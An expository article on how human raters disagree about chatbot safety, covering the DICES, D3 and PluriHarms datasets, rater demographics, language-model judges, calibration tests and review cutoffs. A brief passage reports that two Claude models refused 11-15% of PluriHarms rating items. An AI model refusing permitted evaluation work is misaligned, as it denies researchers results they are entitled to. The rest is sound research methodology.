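Raters in DICES-350 answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and similar problems, each with "yes", "no" or "unsure". These answers determine the rater's overall label, which is "unsafe" if any answer is "yes", "unsure" if there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" if every answer is "no". Just over 60% of the resulting ratings are "safe", 33% are "unsafe" and 6% are "unsure".

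Under this rule, a rater who sees nothing wrong but accidentally answers "yes" to 1% of questions would still label 15% of conversations unsafe, or 21% with the 24 questions of DICES-990. A small "unsafe" share is therefore weak evidence that anyone objects, and shares from the two parts of the dataset are not directly comparable.

In-house safety experts also labelled DICES-350, and their label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%. A classifier trained on the raters' majority would pass that 30% as safe.

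In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% said "unsafe", compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Even with 104 raters, the groups are small enough that the 95% interval for this gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so the average gap across conversations is probably smaller.

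### Other harm ratings

Two other datasets have many votes per item and a finer scale. D3 contains social media comments rated for offensiveness by people in eight world regions. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) analysed it alongside DICES-350 in *GRASP*. To build *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write requests at 11 levels of harm, then selected 150, mostly from the middle levels, where they expected people to disagree.

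| Dataset | What people judged | Items | Raters | Votes per item | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | chatbot replies | 990 | 173 | 60–70 | safe, unsafe, unsure |
| DICES-350 | chatbot replies | 350 | 104 | 104 | safe, unsafe, unsure |
| D3 | social media comments | 4,554 | 4,309 | about 24 | 1–5 |
| PluriHarms | requests to a chatbot | 150 | 100 | 100 | 0–100 |

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset in which raters from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity scored generated images from 0 to 4.

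Datasets of hateful language are larger but have far fewer votes per item. In HS-Brexit, the same six people labelled every tweet, and MD-Agreement has five votes per tweet. HateXplain has three votes per post and uses three labels (hate speech, offensive and neutral). The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has one to five votes per item.

The sexism competition EXIST 2026 used 8,294 memes and short videos in English and Spanish. Its 122 teams made 1,306 submissions, 523 of which predicted vote shares. The main score for these, ICM-soft, penalizes confusing a sexist meme with a harmless one more than confusing two kinds of sexism. The organizers also report cross-entropy for some tasks. They exclude items without a clear majority from the ordinary single-label ranking, which removes many of the contested items.

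Real harm ratings may rarely split into two opposing camps, as the invented item's do. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of answers from eight model releases. Most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and almost none were as wide as 1 to 5. If that is typical, ordered measures' tolerance for blurred predictions is a smaller problem on harm scales than the invented item suggests. But people may well be more polarised about politics or slurs than about a chatbot's answers to test prompts.

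### What the disagreement consists of

Prabhakaran and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For unordered labels, alpha is also roughly the share of the variance in individual votes that comes from differences between items. Alpha is about 0.17 on DICES-350, so a model given only the conversation could explain at most about a sixth of that variance, even if it predicted every annotator distribution perfectly.

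Demographic groups account for little of the remaining disagreement, since people in the same group often disagree too. The table gives alpha within each group and between its members and everyone else.

| Raters (DICES-350) | Within the group | With other raters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
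| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Only the ratio for White men remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute it to these raters' strong preference for "safe" over "unsafe", by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one overall. Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect. On D3 the raters' region mattered more, with a ratio of 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America, but alpha within those regions was only 0.14.

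Similarly, in PluriHarms, features of the request, such as whether it involves a child or a crime, explained 27% of the variance in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits. Most of the variation remained unexplained. Raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings on average, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

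Homan and colleagues found stronger effects in DICES by modelling combinations of traits. East Asian women, for example, were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" label rose from 20% on conversations that experts considered benign to 53% on extreme ones, while for White raters it differed by only 11 percentage points. But only ten raters were Indigenous. Homan and colleagues also contradict themselves about age, reporting in one passage that older raters gave fewer "safe" labels and in another that younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe". These results are a good reason to record demographics, but they are too uncertain to use as corrections.

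Much of the remaining variation comes from individual reactions to particular items, as *Who and What?* also found. Only about half of the effects in that study appeared in both models it compared, although the texts and guidelines were the same and the raters had similar characteristics.

Experts do not necessarily agree with each other more than other raters do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), specialists rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, and only 27% of the variance came from real differences between responses. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, which the paper attributes to different clinical schools of thought. The published reliabilities imply only three raters, so the disagreement may reflect those individuals as much as divisions in the profession. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports low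 agreement on image safety between demographic groups but not among experts. Those experts worked from shared guidelines, which may explain their agreement better than their expertise does.

Some disagreement arises because individual raters are inconsistent. Each DICES-350 rater judged each conversation only once, so the dataset does not reveal how inconsistent they were. The closest figure for toxic text comes from *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), in which five members of a research team gave similar texts the same label 86% to 91% of the time on average. Two raters with identical views and that level of consistency would disagree 9% to 14% of the time. Two randomly chosen DICES-350 raters disagree about 44% of the time, so this much inconsistency would explain between a fifth and a third of their disagreement. If ordinary raters are inconsistent 25% of the time, the rate Xu and Jurgens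 cite for other language tasks, inconsistency would explain more than half. A project can measure its own raters' inconsistency at low cost by showing each rater some items twice.

Predicting which items people will dispute is also harder than predicting how they will judge them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined a benchmark in which physicians check AI answers to health questions against written criteria. The criterion explained 16% of the variance in whether an answer met it, but only 4% to 7% of the variance in whether the physicians disagreed. Part of this difference is noise, because a small group of physicians can agree or disagree by chance.

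*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tries to work out why raters disagree without asking them. The researchers listed 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, and used a text-embedding model to detect which ones appear in each text. They then fitted a simple model for each rater that predicts "safe" unless certain concepts are present. Comparing these models can show, for example, that one rater is judging the user's question when the instructions were to judge the reply. That rater needs better training, whereas an ambiguous policy needs rewriting and a conflict of values needs a decision about whom to follow.

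The models predicted the labels of language-model annotators with over 80% accuracy. People are likely to be less consistent, so their rules may be harder to recover. Oesterling and colleagues also concede that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, since clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. Annotators may see this themselves. In Schouten and colleagues' study of Reddit comments, people who read a comment differently usually accepted the other reading as valid.

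### How well filters and language-model judges match the raters

Li and colleagues tested safety filters and general language models on 50 PluriHarms requests. The table gives the mean absolute error against human ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. "Average examples" means the model saw the average human ratings of 100 other requests, and "personal examples" means it saw ratings by the person whose answers it had to predict.

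| Model | Information used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | none | 0.386 |
| WildGuard filter, yes or no | none | 0.403 |
| WildGuard filter, probability | none | 0.364 |
| SafetyAnalyst filter | average ratings | 0.361 |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1 | average examples | 0.254 |
| GPT-5 | average examples | 0.256 |
| GPT-5 | personal examples | 0.195 |

WildGuard's yes-or-no answers did worse than random ones. They also did worse than a constant answer of 0.5, which would have an error of at most 0.37 if the random answers were spread evenly over the scale. This shows how badly a hard label fits borderline requests, and just using WildGuard's own probability instead reduced the error. The results don't show that WildGuard is a bad filter for clearly dangerous requests, because PluriHarms mostly leaves those out.

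Examples of average ratings barely helped GPT-4.1, while a rater's own earlier answers cut GPT-5's error by about a quarter. This agrees with the 2025 competition, where earlier answers were also far more useful than demographics. But a model minimizes mean absolute error by predicting the median rating, and each model gave only one number per request, so a model could score well even if it could not predict how widely people disagree. Claude Opus 4 refused 15% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11%, so their errors cover only the remaining items.

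A language model used as a judge can fit a pool of raters as a whole but fit one group within it badly. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a model preserves the signal that human annotators share. On DICES-350, two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna), Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B all passed when the test used the whole pool. When a model had to pass separately in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma did, and the other three failed among Latine raters. Those raters agree with one another more than most groups do, which may make a poor fit easier to detect. Running 13 tests also makes a failure by chance more likely, so the result supports testing groups separately but is weak evidence that Gemma is the best judge.

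According to *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), LLM judges without demographic instructions tend to match White, college-educated annotators. Giving instruction-tuned judges a demographic profile to imitate had little effect on average.

A model can pass such a test without predicting the right vote shares. DICES-350 could measure the accuracy of predicted shares well. Always predicting the dataset's overall shares of "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure" would give a Brier score of about 0.09 against the votes, while a perfect model would score about 0.004, which leaves plenty of room to tell good models apart. DICES-990 is also suitable. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, turned it into 27,748 questions averaging 72 answers each.

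### Abstaining when the model and the crowd differ

A platform may want a classifier to leave contested posts to a human moderator. The usual method is to abstain when the probability of the top label is below a threshold. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd-Calibrator*, instead abstain when the classifier's distribution is far from an estimate of how people would vote. Their system has three steps:

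1. A RoBERTa classifier trained on majority labels produces a distribution over the labels.
2. A second, much smaller network estimates the distribution of human votes from the classifier's internal features.
3. The system measures the distance between the two distributions with KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence or total variation distance. It abstains if the distance exceeds a threshold, and otherwise gives the classifier's top label.

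If the system relies on distance alone, it answers even when both distributions are 50–50, because the distance between them is zero. But neither label is then more likely than the other, so Khurana and colleagues also tried adding the entropy of the classifier's distribution to the distance.

Estimating how a crowd would label hate speech was difficult because HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech, which supplied the 52,292 posts, have at most five votes per post. The researchers therefore used two other hate-speech datasets, in which 24 annotators had each labelled more than 2,000 posts. They trained a small network to imitate each annotator and combined the predictions. For natural language inference, they trained the estimator directly on ChaosNLI's 100 votes per pair.

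The table compares the best version of the system with the usual confidence threshold. Each score is the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which is the accuracy on answered items averaged over all abstention rates.

| Test data | Confidence threshold | Crowd-Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, same sources as training | 0.930 | 0.929 |
| Hate speech, Davidson | 0.698 | 0.720 |
| Hate speech, Founta | 0.770 | 0.791 |
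| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.570 | 0.726 |
| Inference, ChaosNLI | 0.811 | 0.858 |
| Inference, ANLI | 0.281 | 0.335 |
| Inference, WANLI | 0.726 | 0.735 |

Adding the crowd estimator brought no benefit on familiar hate speech. The gains on the three unfamiliar hate-speech datasets are hard to attribute to disagreement, because the estimator was trained on additional hate-speech data that the classifier was not trained on and may have helped simply by providing a second prediction. Khurana and colleagues also reported results from whichever group of imitated annotators worked best on each of those datasets. On ANLI, even the better score is about what random guessing among three labels would achieve.

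ChaosNLI is the most convincing case, though it has only 312 test pairs. At 90% accuracy, the confidence threshold let the classifier answer 8% of them. The results for the different distances were:

| Distance | Area, distance alone | Area, entropy added | Answered at 90% accuracy, entropy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.823 | 0.854 | 36% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.830 | 0.844 | 28% |
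| Total variation distance | 0.847 | 0.858 | 36% |

Adding entropy helped more than changing the distance, at least on this dataset. The bias of total variation distance towards majorities matters less here than in training or scoring, because the system compares two predicted distributions, not sampled votes. The baseline was not trained on the ChaosNLI votes, so a fairer comparison would be a classifier that was trained on them and abstains when its confidence is low.

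Khurana and colleagues tested a soft-label classifier with a confidence threshold on hate speech, and it did worse than the majority-label one. At 95% accuracy, it could classify only 32% of posts, compared with 48% for the majority-label classifier. This may be because they made the soft labels by applying a softmax to the vote counts, which gives a post with a single "hate" vote the same target, 0.73, as a post with two votes for "hate" and one against. The classifier therefore couldn't learn to distinguish a disputed post from one that only one person had read.

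### Fairness between groups

Models trained on vote shares might treat groups more fairly, because vote shares keep some trace of minority views. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) compared majority-label training with a range of methods that use label variation. These methods improved fairness under certain configurations, without any separate step to remove bias. This result is more modest than their earlier finding that soft labels nearly always beat majority labels at predicting votes.

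One likely reason is that a fairer prediction doesn't necessarily change the decision. Suppose a targeted group makes up a fifth of the raters, and everyone in it objects to a post, along with 10% of the other raters. The majority label is "safe", while the soft label is 28% "unsafe", which records the objections. But if the platform removes only posts above 50%, it will keep this one whether it trained the classifier on majority or soft labels. Lowering the threshold to 25% would remove the post, but would also remove posts to which a quarter of every group mildly objects.

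### Whose judgments should count

Whether a safety system should mirror its raters is partly a question of values. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately describe differences between raters as diversity, where others call them bias, and do not assume that they should be removed. On this view, safety depends on social and cultural context, and the people who will use a chatbot have a legitimate say in what counts as safe. Majority voting discards the views of anyone outside the majority, and expert labels replace everyone's views with those of a few employees.

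One objection is that some views should not influence the decision. Sap and colleagues found that raters with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. If a model matches such a pool, its output reflects the proportion of people who don't mind a post, which is a poor measure of whether the post does harm. The people a post attacks may also know things that others miss, such as the history behind a phrase. The lynching conversation is a plausible example, and HS-Brexit was built around this concern. Three of its six annotators are Muslim immigrants to the United Kingdom and three are not. A 3–3 split there could mean that the three annotators most likely to be targets see hatred and the other three don't.

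Deferring to the people most exposed to a harm raises several problems, and the first is deciding who they are. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings. But Homan and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and others in which people who often saw others being targeted were less likely to call posts toxic. Being a target and regularly witnessing abuse may have opposite effects. Targets also disagree among themselves, as alpha among Black raters in DICES-350 is only 0.19. Nor would deference always make a filter stricter. Classifiers have wrongly flagged African American English, and its speakers might well want fewer of their posts removed.

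Deferring to experts is more practical when a written policy exists, because people can debate the policy and apply it consistently. Deferring is less convincing on questions the policy leaves open. Where experts and raters disagree on a third of conversations, a developer should find out whether the raters missed a danger or the policy is stricter than users want, which the developer can't tell from the labels alone.

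Separating prediction from decision answers most of these objections to keeping the full distribution. A classifier can predict how each group would vote, and a published policy can then specify whose objections count for which harms. "Jury learning", an approach by Gordon and others that Oesterling and colleagues describe, similarly models individual raters and treats how to combine their votes as a separate choice. Training a model on only the majority label builds in that choice without making it visible.

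Group-based policies need enough raters in each group to limit sampling error. For example, a rule might flag a reply if at least half the raters in any one of five groups call it unsafe. If 40% of every group would call a reply unsafe, the rule should not flag it. But with 20 raters per group, about the size of the racial and ethnic groups in DICES-350, the rule would flag it by chance 75% of the time. With 100 raters per group, this would fall to 13%, but each reply would need 500 votes. A model that learns each group's tendencies across many replies needs far fewer votes per reply, but only if it has been shown to predict each group's shares accurately.

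## How to test calibration on contested safety judgments

DICES-350 has enough votes per conversation to fully test whether a classifier predicts the spread of safety judgments. Suppose a classifier reads each of the 350 conversations and gives probabilities for "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure". The classifier and its scores are hypothetical, but the raters and their votes are real except where marked.

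### The population behind the votes

Of the 104 raters Aroyo and colleagues kept, 25 are White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Forty-nine of the 104 belong to Generation Z. The researchers balanced the pool to compare groups, so it does not match the US population or the users of any particular platform.

Weighting votes to match a platform's users can change the majority judgment. In the "lynching tree" conversation, 59% of the raters chose "unsafe", including 70% of Black raters but only 36% of White raters. Suppose a platform's users were 60% White and 13% Black. Weighting the same votes to match would lower the "unsafe" share to 48%, which is no longer a majority. The weighted share would also be less precise, because the 25 White raters would carry 60% of the weight. It would be about as reliable as an unweighted share from 61 raters.

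A test report should therefore name the pool, any weights and the question the raters answered. The rest of this example uses the unweighted pool.

### Scoring one panel against another

The labels "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure" are unordered, because "unsure" is not a midpoint between the other two, so the choice is between KL divergence and the Brier score. A harm scale from 1 to 5 is ordered and would call for the ranked probability score instead. The Brier score is more practical here because a panel of 52 raters has to take the place of a model. If 6% of people are unsure about a conversation, there is a 4% chance that the panel includes none of them, in which case KL divergence can be infinite.

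You can get a human benchmark by randomly splitting the raters into two panels of 52, scoring one panel's vote shares as predictions of the other's, and averaging the results over many such splits. Baan and colleagues compared 20 votes with the full set of 100 that included them. Using separate panels avoids this overlap.

The expected result follows from the agreement figures for DICES-350. Two randomly chosen raters disagree about 44% of the time, so a panel of n raters has an expected Brier score of 0.44/n against the annotator distribution. Two panels of 52 would score about 0.017 against each other, because each contributes this much noise. A perfect model would score 0.008 against one panel. A model can therefore beat the "human ceiling" of 0.017 just by being less noisy than 52 votes, without being better than people in any interesting sense.

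The benchmark is more useful when reported as the size of the panel that would do as well as the model. If the classifier scores 0.026 against all 104 votes, subtracting the noise floor of 0.004 leaves 0.022. Since 0.44/0.022 is 20, its predictions are about as accurate as the votes of 20 new raters. Always predicting the dataset's overall shares has a corrected score of about 0.09, which is equivalent to a panel of five. So on DICES-350, the three to five votes per item that most projects collect estimate a conversation's vote shares no more accurately than the dataset's overall shares do.

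Randomly splitting a pool of raters into two panels cannot show whether newly recruited raters would vote the same way. Both panels come from the same pool, so once the noise of both is subtracted, the expected distance between them is zero whatever the pool is like.

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, measured this with separate pools in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, who judged the emotions in the same videos of faces. Their measure is a version of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, that compares only raters from different pools:

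κₓ = 1 − (observed disagreement between pools) / (disagreement expected by chance).

For sadness, agreement was 0.51 within Mexico City, 0.52 within Budapest and 0.47 between them, so judgments from one city carried over well to the other. For contentment, agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur but −0.03 between them, so neither pool's judgments could have predicted the other's, even though each pool was fairly consistent.

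Low agreement between pools can also come from low agreement within them. Wong and colleagues therefore divide κₓ by the geometric mean of the two within-pool values. Agreement on awe was about 0.12 within each of the Mexico City and Budapest pools and 0.08 between them, which gives a normalised value of 0.69. This step would matter for DICES-350, where agreement among raters is only about 0.17, because even a perfect replication would have a κₓ of about 0.17.

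Normalised κₓ behaves like a correlation between the two pools' average judgments, so it barely changes when one pool is stricter. Suppose a second pool called every DICES-350 conversation unsafe ten percentage points more often, with those votes moved from "safe". Normalised κₓ would still be about 0.98, but the corrected Brier distance between the pools would be 0.02, nearly as large as the classifier's total error. A calibration test therefore needs both numbers. For a model that will serve people outside the original pool, the distance is also a more realistic ceiling than a random split.

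No second pool has rated DICES-350, but the Indian and US raters of DICES-990 offer a partial substitute.

### Predicted and observed shares

The next step is to check for systematic errors. Sort the conversations by the predicted probability of "unsafe", divide them into five groups of 70, and plot each group's average prediction against its average share of "unsafe" votes. Hypothetical results might be:

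| Predicted "unsafe" | Observed "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 42% | 40% |
| 63% | 60% |

Both columns average 33%, the real overall share. The predictions are slightly too extreme at both ends, which a higher temperature would probably correct.

The same comparison should be repeated at each level of disagreement, because easy cases could hide large errors on contested ones. Tao and colleagues found that errors grow with the entropy of the votes, and experts rated more than 40% of the DICES-350 conversations as benign.

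Sorting conversations by their observed votes can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose each conversation would be called unsafe by 30% of people, and the model predicts exactly 30% for each. With 104 votes per conversation, the third with the most "unsafe" votes would have an average observed share of 35% by chance, so the model's predictions for that third would look five points too low. With five votes per conversation, they would look 22 points too low.

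Having two panels solves this problem, because a tester can sort the conversations by one panel's votes and score the predictions against the other's. Chance errors in the sorting then don't carry over into the score. Sorting by the model's own predicted entropy also works, with the advantage that a platform can do it for new replies.

### Calibrated overall, wrong for each group

A prediction of 59% for the lynching conversation would be exactly right for the pool, 11 percentage points too low for Black raters and 23 points too high for White raters. Errors like these can persist across a whole dataset while the overall plot looks perfect. Suppose a quarter of the raters belong to a group that the replies often target:

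| Predicted "unsafe" | All raters | Targeted group | Other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 7% |
| 30% | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% | 72% | 56% |

These hypothetical predictions match the pool at every level, but they are 9 to 15 points too low for the targeted group and 3 to 5 points too high for everyone else. The larger group has the smaller error because it has more weight in the average. Adjusting the temperature would not help, since no single prediction can be right for both groups. The model would need a separate output for each group, or its developer would have to state that its predictions apply only to the pool as a whole.

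Scores for different groups are comparable only after subtracting each group's noise floor. If raters disagree as much within groups as overall, the Brier floor is 0.018 for the 25 White raters and 0.034 for the 13 multiracial raters. Without the correction, a model would seem least accurate for the smallest groups even if it predicted every group perfectly.

### Error bars that include the raters

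Most significance tests treat the human labels as fixed and account only for variation in the test items. In *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested whether this matters. They simulated test sets of 1,000 items, with five responses per item from the human raters and five from each of two models, so they could compare p-values estimated from a single test set with the true p-value. When the models differed only slightly, resampling items and keeping only the first response to each gave estimates that were off by at least 0.06, more than the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Keeping all five responses reduced the smallest error to 0.002.

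Their method treats the votes on one item as unrelated to the votes on the next. But in DICES-350 the same people rated everything, so one strict rater raises the "unsafe" share of all 350 conversations. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, compared two ways of resampling this dataset. One draws votes separately for each conversation, and the other draws whole raters, with all their votes. They simulated a model that answers just like the raters and a worse one with 20% of its answers scrambled, then looked for the smallest number of ratings that could distinguish the two at p < 0.05:

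| Measure | Votes drawn separately | Whole raters drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |
| F1 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| KL divergence | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Absolute error of vote shares | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Ignoring the raters' identities made most comparisons look more certain than they were. Absolute error needed few ratings because random scrambling makes the worse model's answers more evenly spread, which absolute error readily penalises. That is not a good reason to prefer it, since a worse model that erased minority views could still beat the better one on absolute error.

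The extra uncertainty comes from differences between raters, as a rough calculation shows. If an agreement of 0.17 applies to the "unsafe" label, the true "unsafe" share varies between conversations with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. Suppose raters' personal rates of choosing "unsafe" have a standard deviation of 20 points. (The real figure can be computed from the released votes.) The 95% interval for the overall "unsafe" share would then be about ±2.1 points if votes were drawn separately, but ±4.4 if whole raters were drawn.

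The full procedure for comparing two classifiers on DICES-350 is:

1. Draw 350 conversations at random with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 104 raters in the same way, keeping each rater's votes on all the drawn conversations. Draw within demographic groups if recruitment fixed their sizes.
3. Compute the difference between the two classifiers' Brier scores.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of differences.

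Resampling the difference between two classifiers' scores is safer than resampling each score. Drawing raters with replacement adds sampling noise to that already in the votes, which raises each classifier's average score by about 0.004. The difference between two Brier scores depends on the vote shares only through a weighted sum, so the added noise cancels out on average. It also cancels for differences in KL divergence, but not in Jensen–Shannon or Manhattan distance.

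Rater noise also limits comparisons between groups. With the same hypothetical spread of 20 points, the gap between the average "unsafe" shares of the 23 Black and 25 White raters would have an interval of about ±11 points, and adding conversations would barely narrow it.

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of rater pool. Agreement about which faces showed contemplation was 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, and Wong and colleagues point out that a bootstrap would miss such variation entirely because it assumes a fixed rater population.

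### More conversations or more votes

A project with a budget for 5,000 ratings could collect five votes on each of 1,000 replies or 100 votes on each of 50, and published advice on which to choose conflicts. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated model comparisons based on real rating datasets. When they scored models by absolute error or earth mover's distance, adding votes per item helped most, in some cases up to 100 votes or more. With 1,000 items, absolute error needed at least 25 raters per item. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped most, because small changes in the votes seldom change which model is closer.

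*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to unordered labels. For every dataset tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient set of ratings almost always had more than ten per item.

*Don't Label Twice*, by contrast, proves that labeling as many items as possible once each is the best way to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that rating n documents once each ranks systems more consistently than rating n/2 documents twice each.

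The measure explains much of the conflict. Suppose every vote comes from a different person. The difference between two models' average Brier scores over N items then has a variance of

(V_items + V_votes/m)/N = (m × V_items + V_votes)/(N × m),

where V_items is how much the true difference varies between items and V_votes is the noise from a single vote. The denominator on the right is the total budget, so the variance is lowest with one vote per item. Absolute error and earth mover's distance don't have this property, because sparse votes distort them instead of just adding noise that averages out.

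In the studies that favour more votes per item, the simulated models give as many sampled answers per item as the human panel. Adding votes therefore reduces noise in the models' answers as well as in the human ones. A classifier that outputs probabilities has no such sampling noise, so these studies probably overstate how many votes per item are needed to test it.

The number of different raters can matter more than either quantity. The table shows the standard error of the overall "unsafe" share for several ways of allocating 5,000 ratings, under the same assumptions about conversations and raters as before.

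| Raters | Replies | Votes per reply | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 250 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 1.0 |

Having the same five people rate every reply is by far the worst design, although it collects as many votes per reply as the best one. Using ten times as many raters, each doing a tenth of the work, cuts the error by more than half, but recruiting and training them costs more.

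A few votes per reply are enough to estimate averages, but sorting replies by disagreement or checking decisions near a cutoff requires many. A sensible compromise is to spend part of the budget on a large set of replies with a few votes each, drawn from many raters, and the rest on a small set with 50 to 100 votes each.

Training data can have fewer votes per item. When Kohli trained models on ChaosNLI, about ten votes were enough for most of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but entropy correlation needed 20 to 50.

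### From scores to decisions

Suppose a platform sends a reply to human review when the predicted "unsafe" share passes 20%. Two hypothetical models, X and Y, predict the following shares for 300 replies, 100 in each row:

| True "unsafe" share | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 15% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% |

Each model is wrong by ten points on 100 replies, so both have an average Brier score of 0.0067. But Y makes every decision correctly, while X fails to send 100 replies to review. If the cutoff were 55%, X would make every decision correctly and Y would miss the 100 most widely condemned replies.

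KL divergence ranks Y as better (0.007 against 0.011) because it penalises the same error more when the true share is small. That ranking happens to be right for a 20% cutoff, but it would be wrong for a 55% cutoff.

A better score can be derived from the review rule. A 20% cutoff implies that a review is worthwhile if more than a fifth of people would object. The score therefore adds the observed "unsafe" share minus 0.20 for each reply sent to review, and nothing for the others. Model X earns 40 points, all from the replies with a 60% share. Model Y also sends the replies with a 25% share to review, which add 0.05 each, and earns the maximum of 45. Model X gets a third of the decisions wrong but loses only a ninth of the available points, because its mistakes are all close calls. If company policy promises a review for every reply above the cutoff, counting the missed replies is fairer.

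Sparse votes are enough for the points score, because the votes enter it as a simple sum, but not for counting wrong decisions. If 25% of people consider a reply unsafe, the observed share will be 20% or less about 11% of the time with 104 votes and 63% of the time with five. With five votes, most of the apparent mistakes on such replies would be correct decisions.

The Brier score is, up to a constant factor, the average loss on the points score over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who does not know how others will use the model. A platform with one fixed rule should report both the Brier score and the points score under that rule.

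Many conversations in DICES-350 would fall close to the 20% cutoff. *Forest vs Tree* fits a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model of how sets of shares vary, to the dataset's votes. Under that fit, about 75% of conversations have a true "unsafe" share above 20%, and about 24% have one within five percentage points of the cutoff. The raters' agreement implies that the shares vary more between conversations than they do under this fit. With the wider spread, the figures are roughly 70% and 19%.

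Either way, the rule would send most of the dataset to review, partly because the conversations are adversarial and partly because a single "yes" makes a rating "unsafe". Accidental answers alone could produce a 15% share of "unsafe" ratings, so 20% is a very low cutoff for this questionnaire. The platform should choose its cutoff using votes on ordinary traffic, collected with the same questions it will use later.

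### Harms that the raters miss

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, and only 3% of raters notice the danger. A classifier that predicts 3% gets a perfect score. Both panels agree, the calibration plot is straight in every group, and more votes only make the result look more certain. A second pool of lay raters would probably miss the danger too, so κₓ would not reveal it.

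Comparison with experts can catch some of these cases. In 30% of DICES-350 conversations, the expert said unsafe and the majority of raters said safe. A 20% cutoff would still send some of these to review, because a minority of raters called them unsafe. To measure what the cutoff misses, a developer can use the released labels to compute the share of unreviewed conversations that the expert called unsafe. Someone then has to read those conversations to find out why the expert disagreed. Developers can also add replies with known but subtle harms to the test set and report the results on them separately, since averaging them with the rest would hide them.

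Experts also share blind spots, especially about slang, local history and new kinds of abuse. User reports and records of actual harm are slower and messier than labels, but they do not depend on a rater spotting the danger in advance.

A good result on DICES-350 also may not hold for a current chatbot, because the dataset's conversations have at most five turns and come from a system that predates 2023. The votes have been public since 2023, so they may be in a language model's training data. A developer can check for this by repeating the test with new votes on a few dozen unpublished conversations.
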